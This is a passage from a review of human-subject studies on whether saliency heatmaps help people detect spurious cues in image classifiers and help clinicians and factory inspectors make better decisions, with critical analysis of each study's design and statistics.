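Studies that use forward prediction to test understanding have found mixed results for heatmaps. Müller found no study of this task in which heatmaps helped consistently. Two studies found that they didn't help, and Shen and Huang found that they made participants do worse. In the others, the result depended on factors such as the classifier's accuracy, the attribution method or what participants had to work out. Heatmaps had their clearest success with a classifier that recognised wolves by their background.

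## Finding spurious cues and bugs in a classifier

If a classifier recognises wolves by their background, a developer would want to find that fault before release. Colin and colleagues tested whether people understood this fault by asking them to predict the classifier's output. In other studies, participants say more directly whether they would trust a classifier, which of two they would choose or what they would change.

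### Planting a fault

Researchers usually plant the fault themselves, as with the posts in the herring gull photographs. They can train a second, sound classifier on photographs in which posts are equally common for every species, and then check that only the faulty one relies on posts.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a spurious score for this check. Let $j$ be the class that went with the cue in training. They take images that lack the cue and that the classifier doesn't assign to $j$, add the cue, and count how often the label changes to $j$:

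$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label for image $x$. They count a classifier as faulty if its score is above 0.85, and as sound if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every cue tested. A classifier in between relies on the cue some of the time, so the question of whether to release it would have no clear right answer.

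Participants then look at some predictions, with or without heatmaps, and judge the classifier. It is easy to have them rate how willing they would be to release it. It also helps to ask what they think the classifier relies on, because people can reject a faulty classifier for the wrong reason.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The one trained on the original posts was right on 94.0 per cent of held-out posts but on only 57.3 per cent of pages from websites on the same subjects, because it relied on things like headers and authors' names. The one trained on cleaned posts scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent, so choosing by the usual test accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier. Mechanical Turk workers who saw which words had influenced the predictions mostly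 picked the one trained on cleaned posts.

Other workers repaired the worse classifier by marking words that shouldn't matter, and the retrained versions did better on the websites. Repair is harder with a heatmap, because a developer who finds that a classifier relies on snow can't delete "snow" from a list of features and may have to collect different training photographs.

### Why one classifier must be sound

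Suppose that 50 per cent of people without heatmaps and 70 per cent with them advise against releasing the gull classifier that relies on posts. If the study included only that classifier, the researchers would report a benefit of 20 points. But heatmaps might also raise the share who advise against releasing the sound classifier, from 20 to 40 per cent. The heatmaps would then have made people more suspicious of both classifiers without helping them tell the two apart, and sensitivity would fall slightly, from 0.84 to 0.78.

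Participants should also see the sound classifier's heatmaps for photographs that contain posts. Heatmaps can highlight a cue that the classifier ignores, so a highlighted post could cause a false alarm. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then measured how closely each SmoothGrad map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

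| Images with a tag | Classifier that relies on the tag | Sound classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For the knee X-rays and dog images, the maps were almost as similar to the ideal map when the classifier didn't use the tag as when it did. The measure compares whole images, so two maps can get similar scores partly because both are mostly dark, and a viewer might still see a difference between them. Even so, a highlighted tag is much weaker evidence of a fault than it appears.

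People seem to have the same difficulty with classifiers that don't rely on spurious cues. According to Müller, a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues found that heatmaps helped people recognise when a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, but were less helpful for recognising when it didn't.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known fault-finding experiment tested only a flawed classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, using values from an early layer of Google's Inception network as its input. They picked the photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

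The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, and in the other two the classifier labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

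| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase in mentions of snow is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts don't show which students changed their answers, but in the least favourable case, 15 students started mentioning snow and 2 stopped, which gives p = 0.002 in a sign test. The evidence for trust is weaker, with p = 0.09 in the least favourable case.

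The study had no control group, so the explanations may not have caused the whole increase. Twelve students had already thought of snow from the photographs and labels alone, and both of the classifier's errors fit that idea. Others might have noticed the pattern on a second look, especially since being asked the same questions again suggests that there is something to find. The study also doesn't show whether students would have lost trust in a sound classifier after seeing its heatmaps.

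The hand-picked photographs made the fault unusually clear. In an ordinary collection, perhaps four in five wolves would stand on snow, and a classifier might use both the snow and the animal's ears and muzzle. Its heatmaps would then highlight some of each, and viewers would have to judge how much highlighted snow indicated a fault.

A user can also recognise a fault and still trust the classifier. After seeing the explanations, three students still trusted it but only two did not mention snow or the background, so at least one of the three did mention it.

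### Dog classifiers with four kinds of fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included a fault-free classifier and several faults. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom reported experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of dogs from four breeds at a time, with a ResNet-50's labels and heatmaps. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for each rating.

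| Condition | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Sound | Trained the classifier on ordinary photographs of ten breeds |
| Spurious backgrounds | Gave each breed its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles |
| Wrong labels | Randomised all the training labels |
| Re-initialised weights | Reset the network's last layer to random values |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Showed the sound classifier breeds it had never learned |

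Participants firmly rejected the classifier in the last three conditions, but mostly because of its labels. People can see without a heatmap that something is wrong when a classifier calls a pug a Saint Bernard, and a developer would also find such faults by measuring accuracy on a few labelled photographs. Including these faults in a heatmap study therefore reveals little about the maps, except that people ignore them when the labels are more informative.

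The spurious backgrounds were a better test. Participants saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, so the classifier could identify the breeds correctly by relying on the backgrounds. The average ratings depended heavily on the attribution method.

| Classifier | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

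With gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, participants rated the sound classifier more than 1.5 points higher than the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty one about a quarter of a point higher. Participants with Integrated Gradients were as undecided about the sound classifier as about the faulty one. A researcher who looked only at the faulty classifier might have concluded that they were undecided about the fault.

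Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants rejected the classifier with spurious backgrounds less convincingly than they rejected the other classifiers. With each method, most participants said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. They may have thought that naming the breeds correctly made the product good enough to sell.

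The study doesn't describe a group that worked without heatmaps, so it can't show how much the maps helped. The altered backgrounds may have looked odd enough to make people suspicious even without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely less on labels in a field they know nothing about, since they couldn't tell which labels were wrong.

### When people don't know which cue to look for

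Participants in all these experiments would have had an easier task if someone had told them to watch the background. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of such a warning. They told some of their 200 participants that the dog classifier might rely on spurious cues and did not warn the others. About half of all participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

Depending on the condition, participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations. These were SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation on the same 1-to-5 scale.

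| Explanation | Not warned: sound classifier | Not warned: faulty classifier | Warned: sound classifier | Warned: faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifier without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. They do not count a median of 3 as a clear rejection because it is the middle of the scale.

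The result looks better for heatmaps when judged by whether people could tell the two classifiers apart. Without explanations, the faulty classifier's median rating was the same as the sound one's among people who had not been warned, and a point higher among those who had. With SmoothGrad, the sound classifier's median was a point higher in both groups. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and while warned participants rated the faulty classifier lower with SmoothGrad than without explanations, the difference was not significant.

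An unknown cue is hard to find partly because people may not inspect the images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays but relies on a hospital tag. A heatmap can reveal this only if the X-ray has a tag and the map is for the class that the tag signals. If 2 per cent of the X-rays have a tag, an engineer who looks at 20 at random has a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She would need to look at about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. An engineer who already suspects tags can go straight to the X-rays that have them.

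Some cues are also hard to recognise in a heatmap. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds of one class, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed that the classifier relied on the blur. Even if a map had highlighted the whole background, a viewer couldn't have known from it whether the blur, the colour or the scenery mattered.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general conclusion. It proposes an automatic way to compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the spurious cue, and argues that some of them may be effective. If so, some explanations differ measurably between sound and faulty classifiers. People would still have to notice the difference, usually without a sound classifier's maps for comparison.

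Knowing the candidate cues doesn't always help either. Müller describes a 2018 study by Been Kim and colleagues in which the classifier could use either the picture itself or a caption. In some cases, participants could not tell from the heatmaps which it had used. This is harder than spotting an odd highlight, because the participant has to compare two highlighted areas and decide which one determined the label. If the map colours both, the viewer might assume that the larger or brighter area mattered more, or that the classifier used the picture because it was supposed to. Removing the caption and running the classifier again would show which one it relied on, without a heatmap.

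### How developers search, and when they stop

Researchers think of planted faults in advance and make them detectable. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging (2021)* warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world situations and proposes a shared collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models. Interviews can also help because they cover searches in which nobody knows beforehand whether there is a fault.

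Müller summarises two such studies with professional developers, by Balayn and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023). The developers used heatmaps to form hypotheses about which features a classifier relied on, to spot highlights in unreasonable places and to work out why it lacked robustness. Balayn and colleagues also found that heatmaps can help developers realise that a classifier may have a bug even when it labels images correctly. Developers can't detect that kind of bug from accuracy alone if the test images contain the same spurious cue as the training images.

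But some of the developers in Balayn and colleagues' study stopped searching too early, once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. They also tended to assume, wrongly, that features highlighted in correctly labelled images were relevant and that those highlighted in wrongly labelled images were irrelevant.

A few examples show little about how widespread a fault is. If a developer looks at five randomly chosen photographs of herring gulls and the map highlights the post in three, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. That range is meaningless if the developer chose the photographs because they were striking. A better next step is to edit posts into a few hundred photographs and count how many labels change, as in the spurious score. The developer should then return to the heatmaps and look for a second fault, because a classifier that no longer relies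 on the posts may still rely on the water behind them.

The developers in Sun and colleagues' study did not always know what to do about the problems they found, so even a confirmed fault may not have an obvious fix.

### When even an oracle map didn't clearly help

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave participants tasks that resemble a developer's decisions. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions.

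In the model selection task, participants compared two ResNet18 networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels. For the other, the researchers filled the "train or bus" class with cars, vans and trucks, so it detected the wrong vehicles. Participants studied 32 images with both networks' predictions and confidence scores. They then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right on a new image and 3 about which to use at a station if the company wanted to avoid false alarms or missed vehicles.

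In the counterfactual simulation task, participants saw an image, the correctly trained network's prediction and a copy of the image with a large blurred rectangle. They had to say whether the blur would change the prediction. Again, they had 32 examples to learn from and 12 questions to answer.

One group had no heatmaps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle" map, either only with the 32 examples or also with the questions. The researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules instead of computing them from the network. In the selection task, if the network detected a train or bus, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle, provided the image had one. If the network detected neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident network's map had the brighter highlight. Anyone who understood these rules and saw the maps during the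 questions could always have told which network was right.

| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
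| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after a correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was the group that saw SmoothGrad maps during the selection questions, which did worse than the group without heatmaps (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083) and no better than guessing.

The study was too small to rule out useful effects. Each group had only five to seven people, which gave the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 68 to about 89 per cent, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The 95 per cent interval for the benefit of the oracle maps during the selection questions runs from about −5 to 21 points, and is probably too narrow because it treats every answer as independent. SmoothGrad produced both the best and the worst selection scores, which also suggests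 that the results depended heavily on who was in each group.

The oracle result still shows that people don't automatically understand a heatmap that contains the answer. Participants scored 75.6 per cent when they could have scored 100. Their descriptions of the maps varied widely, and one person who had seen oracle maps with the examples thought a network was detecting "long horizontal smears". Explaining the rules might have raised the scores considerably.

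The written answers contain a clearer sign of harm. In the blur task, a simple rule covered half of the images: if the network hadn't detected a train or bus, blurring didn't change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this rule, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 who saw oracle maps. The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002, Fisher's exact test), although the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. People with heatmaps seem to have focused on the highlighted parts of individual images and missed a pattern in the predictions.

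### Müller's more favourable verdict

Müller nevertheless concludes that heatmaps help most consistently with finding bugs and biases, and cites eight publications in support. These publications are not fully independent. Two are the interview studies with developers, and two are the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, who drew pessimistic conclusions. Another two, by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, share a lead author and a similar design. The husky study had no control group. Müller acknowledges that participants in the Adebayo experiments did not fully reject the faulty classifiers, but counts lower ratings as a benefit.

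The experiment by Im and colleagues, which is not among the eight, tested a different kind of fault, so it doesn't directly contradict them. Heatmaps for a classifier that relies on snow highlight the wrong part of the image, but heatmaps for a network that mistakes cars for trains highlight the cars, where a viewer would expect a vehicle detector to look. Participants could see this fault without heatmaps, from the label "train or bus" on a picture of a car. Im and colleagues say they did not test spurious correlations.

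The studies also differed in what people had to do with what they had learned. The husky students only had to name the cue and say whether they trusted the classifier. Im and colleagues' participants had to apply their understanding to one image after another. Five of the 12 people who saw oracle maps described the car detector's false alarms on cars, compared with one of the six people without maps, but the oracle groups did not choose the better network significantly more often. A developer deciding whether to collect new training data may need only a general description of the problem, but someone deciding which of two networks to believe about a particular photograph needs to be able to apply that description to the photograph.

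## Heatmaps in medical diagnosis and industrial inspection

Unlike developers, who use heatmaps to judge a classifier, radiologists and factory inspectors use the classifier's advice to judge images. For them, a heatmap is worth adding if it leads to more correct diagnoses or fewer faulty products than the advice alone.

### What changes with experts

Experts working without help are sometimes more accurate than the AI. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested doctors who grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, unaided retina specialists were 62.3 per cent accurate, general ophthalmologists 46.3 per cent and the algorithm 57.9 per cent. Copying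 the algorithm would have raised the general ophthalmologists' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points and lowered the specialists' by more than 4. With the algorithm's help, the general ophthalmologists matched its accuracy and the specialists exceeded it.

Some of experts' mistakes also do more harm than others. If a doctor misses a tumour, the patient may die, but a false alarm usually leads only to another scan. Medical studies therefore report two figures. The detection rate, which doctors call "sensitivity" (a different quantity from the $d'$ of signal detection theory), is the share of diseased cases that the doctor detects. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the doctor correctly clears. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. If 7 scans in 50 show a lesion, a doctor who calls every scan healthy is right 86 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only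 50 per cent.

A heatmap may also help the user find the relevant part of the image. A lesion on a chest X-ray can be small and easy to overlook, unlike a gull in a bird photograph. A heatmap that draws the radiologist's eye to the lesion could help even if the radiologist learns nothing about how the classifier works. An arrow would do the same, so the control heatmap in such a study should also mark the suspicious spot.

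### Reading the same cases twice

Most medical experiments on heatmaps are reader studies, in which the "readers" are the clinicians who interpret the images. The researchers collect archived cases with a known diagnosis, ideally from a biopsy. The readers diagnose every case without AI, wait several weeks and then diagnose the same cases with it. Comparing each reader's two scores on the same cases helps because few clinicians have time to take part.

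The waiting time is called the washout period, and it gives readers a chance to forget the cases. However, their answers also drift in the meantime, as a mammography study shows. Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, had four radiologists classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant, and then do it again six weeks later, both times without AI. Agreement between a radiologist's two sets of answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.31 to 0.60. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

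$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, which is about 0.5 when half the answers fall in each category. The radiologists must have given a different answer the second time for roughly 20 to 35 per cent of the lesions, or 40 to 70 of the 200. When they later saw the AI's output, each changed only about 21 answers. Rereading therefore changed two to three times as many answers as the AI did. A study that compares one unaided reading with one aided reading some weeks later can't separate these two kinds of change case by case, so it has to rely on the assumption that rereading changes answers equally in both directions.

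Practice is a bigger problem because it mostly raises accuracy. In an invented example, radiologists are right on 80 per cent of cases on a first reading without heatmaps. Heatmaps add 2 percentage points, and any second reading adds 3 because the cases are familiar.

| Group | First reading | Second reading | Score with maps minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps first | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
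| With maps first | 82% | 83% | −1 point |

If every radiologist were in the first group, the researchers would report a benefit of 5 points. With half of them in each group, the effect of practice cancels out, and the average of +5 and −1 gives the true effect of 2 points. This works only if practice helps both groups equally. Radiologists who see the heatmaps first may remember where a tumour was, which would raise their later unaided score and hide some of the benefit. Even a study that varies the order therefore needs a washout period.

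*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports an impressive result, but the study did not take these precautions. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with Grad-CAM maps from a real classifier. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, so the average radiologist made about one mistake instead of about 30. Reading time fell by about 25 per cent.

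All three radiologists saw the images without maps first, and the paper describes neither a washout period nor a second reading without maps, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images again. The time saved is even weaker evidence that the maps helped, because people speed up with practice. In the retinopathy study, grading became faster during the experiment in every condition, including the one without AI.

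Two other features of the study make the gain hard to interpret. First, the 912 test images came from only 24 patients, or 38 images each. A radiologist who spots a tumour in one slice of a lung will probably recognise it in the next, so the images are far from 912 separate tests. Second, the classifier was 99.5 per cent accurate on the test set. If its heatmaps looked different for cancerous and healthy lungs, the radiologists could have inferred its prediction from the heatmap and copied it, and the gain would then be due to the prediction.

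The study could have answered most of these objections simply by adding another group of radiologists who read the images twice without maps, seeing the classifier's prediction only the second time.

### Separating the map from the prediction

Sayres and colleagues did include a condition with predictions but no heatmaps. Ten ophthalmologists graded the severity of disease in 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes, using a five-step scale. They worked unaided, with a bar chart of the algorithm's predicted grades, or with the bar chart and an Integrated Gradients heatmap from the same algorithm. The table gives the results for detecting at least moderate disease.

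| Condition | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The grades account for most of the improvement. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had at least moderate disease, doctors who saw the grades would find about 8 more of the 100 than unaided doctors and raise 4 or 5 more false alarms. If they also saw heatmaps, they would find about 1 more patient and raise about 5 more false alarms. The confidence intervals for the two aided conditions overlap widely, so the small differences between them may be due to chance. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases, grades with heatmaps were no more effective than grades alone.

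Showing doctors both grades and heatmaps made grading more accurate for patients with retinopathy (p < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). "No disease" is the lowest step on the scale, so any mistake about a healthy eye is an over-diagnosis. The heatmaps may have led to these mistakes by highlighting parts of the image even when nothing was wrong. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, a harmless speck in a healthy eye can be coloured as strongly as a haemorrhage in a diseased one. A doctor who thinks the colour marks an abnormality, rather than a spot that influenced the prediction, will then see disease that isn't there. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving out the map whenever the algorithm predicts a healthy eye.

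Even a large improvement is weak evidence that heatmaps help if the study has no prediction-only condition. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, tested six radiologists on ultrasound images from 173 patients. The radiologists had to distinguish phyllodes tumours, which need surgery, from fibroadenomas, which usually need only monitoring. They first diagnosed the cases unaided, then again four weeks later with the model's prediction, its probability scores and a Grad-CAM map.

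| Radiologists | Unaided | With prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Two seniors | 82.7% | 87.6% |
| Two attending radiologists | 67.7% | 76.6% |
| Two residents | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The model alone was 87.3 per cent accurate. Residents improved by almost 18 points, but would have improved by 23 if they had copied the model every time. The model's predictions could therefore explain the whole improvement, and the heatmaps may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Five of the six radiologists also have the same initials as some of the paper's authors, so the readers may well have known what result their colleagues hoped for. The same is true of all four readers in the mammography study.

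Yan and colleagues told the radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heat lay beyond the edge of the tumour or if the map was mostly blue. They gave this rule because the model's maps for its wrong predictions had missed important features of the tumours. Other researchers could usefully copy and test this kind of rule. They can check it without participants by counting how often it flags wrong and right predictions in a new set of cases. If it separates them well, a further experiment could compare radiologists who know the rule with radiologists who see the same maps without it.

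### Showing the heatmap before the diagnosis

Another way to isolate the heatmap's effect is to show it before the AI's answer. The clinician commits to a diagnosis, sees the heatmap and may change the diagnosis, then sees the AI's answer and may change it again. There is no gap between the steps, so the drift between readings that the mammography study found can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also count how many changes were right.

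Jungmann and colleagues used this procedure immediately after their second unaided reading. The classifier was a ResNet50, and the heatmaps were generated by occlusion. All the lesions were in BI-RADS 4, a category for suspicious findings that call for a biopsy. Biopsies had shown that 101 were benign and 99 were malignant.

| What the radiologists had seen | Detection rate | Specificity | Accuracy |
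|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram only | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| Heatmap added | 76.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Prediction and confidence score added | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The classifier's detection rate and specificity (76 and 70 per cent) give it an accuracy of about 73 per cent. The radiologists were slightly more accurate than that without help, and more accurate still with all the aids. Copying the classifier could not have produced this improvement, so they must have followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

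The heatmap alone contributed little or nothing to this. Of the changes that radiologists made because of the heatmap alone, 55 per cent were wrong. With only two possible diagnoses, that should have lowered accuracy, but the published table shows it rising from 75.0 to 75.3 per cent at this step, and the detection rate and specificity in the same row imply 76.5 per cent. None of these inconsistent figures shows a clear benefit, and the reported p-value for the heatmap step is 0.84.

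A map on its own was of little use here because the radiologists saw images already cropped to the lesion, so the map couldn't help them find it. They also didn't yet know whether the heat counted towards "benign" or "malignant". They found the maps unintuitive at first because the heat lay mostly along the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, whereas they were looking for signs such as asymmetry or distorted tissue.

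The heatmap may have become more useful once the radiologists knew the prediction. They said that a confidence score of 70 to 80 per cent together with a plausible heatmap led them to revise their decision, and three of the four valued the map as a check on the algorithm. But no group saw the prediction and confidence score without a map, so we can't tell whether the map contributed to the final 2.5 points. There were also only four readers, and their overall gain of 2.8 points was barely significant (p = 0.045).

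Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a similar order with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant judged whether three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, from a pool of 21, showed anything wrong, such as a fracture. The heatmaps and diagnoses came from a ResNet-152 that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21. Calling every examination normal would have scored the same, because 12 were normal.

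| Examinations | Before any AI output | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| With pathology | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| Without pathology | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Seeing the heatmap made participants worse at recognising pathology. In an analysis that gave students and qualified radiographers equal weight, accuracy on the pathological examinations fell from 65.9 to 57.6 per cent after the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose to 72.4 per cent after the diagnosis. Students account for most of the fall. Their accuracy dropped by almost 13 points, compared with 4 points for qualified radiographers, and they were more likely to say that the heatmap had changed their mind (23.5 against 14.3 per cent). The first number in the table's top row doesn't fit the rows below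 it, which imply an initial accuracy of about 54 per cent, so the heatmaps probably lowered overall accuracy slightly.

When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 3.5 points after they saw the heatmap and by only another 1.3 after they then saw the diagnosis. Rainey and colleagues don't report this as a significant effect, but a possible explanation is that a classifier that overlooks a fracture tends to highlight some other part of the bone, so the viewer looks in the wrong place, with no confidence score to suggest caution. The score would not always have helped, since it was 99.3 per cent for one of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

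The diagnosis may have helped less than the table shows. Participants judged each image separately before and after seeing the heatmap, but after seeing the diagnosis they judged the whole examination, and by then they had seen all its images again. A fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side, so a second look at both views could have improved their answers without any AI. Participants also judged the whole examination just before they saw the diagnosis. That would have been the right comparison, but the published analysis leaves it out.

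### When the heatmap points to a defect

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two preregistered experiments in which experts had to find something small. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, ran the first at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers looked at photographs of 200 circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. Twenty-eight boards had faults, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board, and used an interface modelled on the one they used at work.

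Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board. A score below 90 meant that the AI had flagged a possible defect. The workers knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the board deviated from a faultless one. The heatmaps were real output from the computer vision system. Each worker used only one display, so practice couldn't favour either display.

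The second experiment followed the same plan with radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. After exclusions, the first experiment had 48 workers and the second had 113 radiologists.

| Measure | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
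| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers found more defects, rejected fewer good boards and took no longer to decide. They also became better at both following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones, a combination that is rare in heatmap studies. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity ($d'$) rose from about 2.6 to 4.1 while their criterion hardly moved, which means the heatmaps helped them tell good advice from bad and didn't just make them more willing to take it.

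The evidence about wrong predictions is limited, though. The AI alone detected 92.9 per cent of the defects and had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent. These figures imply that it missed two defective boards and raised three false alarms, so each worker had only five wrong predictions to overrule. The difference between 86.4 and 96.9 per cent is about half a board per worker, and a different set of five mistakes might have been easier or harder to notice.

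Workers who saw only the AI's score were 7 points less accurate than the AI alone. Those who also saw heatmaps were slightly more accurate than the AI on average, and 73 per cent of them did better than it. A company considering leaving the decision to the AI would therefore gain less than 1 point by employing inspectors with heatmaps. If the company needs a person to decide anyway, adding heatmaps would gain it the full 7.7 points.

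Senoner and colleagues argue that, "from an AI perspective", the heatmap contains no more information than the score, since the AI is equally accurate with or without it. But the heatmap gives the worker a location. A worker who sees only a score of 60 has to search the whole board for a fault within a few seconds, while a hot patch over an empty socket leaves one place to check. Anyone can see that a component is missing once they know where to look. Consistent with this, when the experiment was repeated with lay people from Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the experts'. A plain box around the suspicious area might have worked equally well, but the experiments did not test one.

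### Why the radiologists gained less

With heatmaps, the radiologists' balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms on healthy patients. The published rates imply that specificity rose from about 68 to 77 per cent, which means that each radiologist wrongly suspected a lesion in about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14. That would spare some patients an unnecessary scan. In the retinopathy study, by contrast, heatmaps led to more over-diagnosis.

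The radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled fewer of its wrong ones. The corresponding $d'$ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, while the criterion moved from −0.20 to −0.45. Much of the benefit therefore came from radiologists accepting the AI's advice more readily, which helped because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. This matches Müller's finding that in tasks about the image, heatmaps usually helped only when the AI was right. If radiologists behaved the same way with a worse AI, the heatmaps would still increase the number of correct answers unless the AI was wrong more than about 58 per cent of the time.

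That calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but the most dangerous ones here are the lesions that the AI overlooked. The AI detected five of the seven lesions (71.4 per cent), so it overlooked only two. Two X-rays are far too few to show whether heatmaps make radiologists more likely to miss a lesion, however many radiologists look at them.

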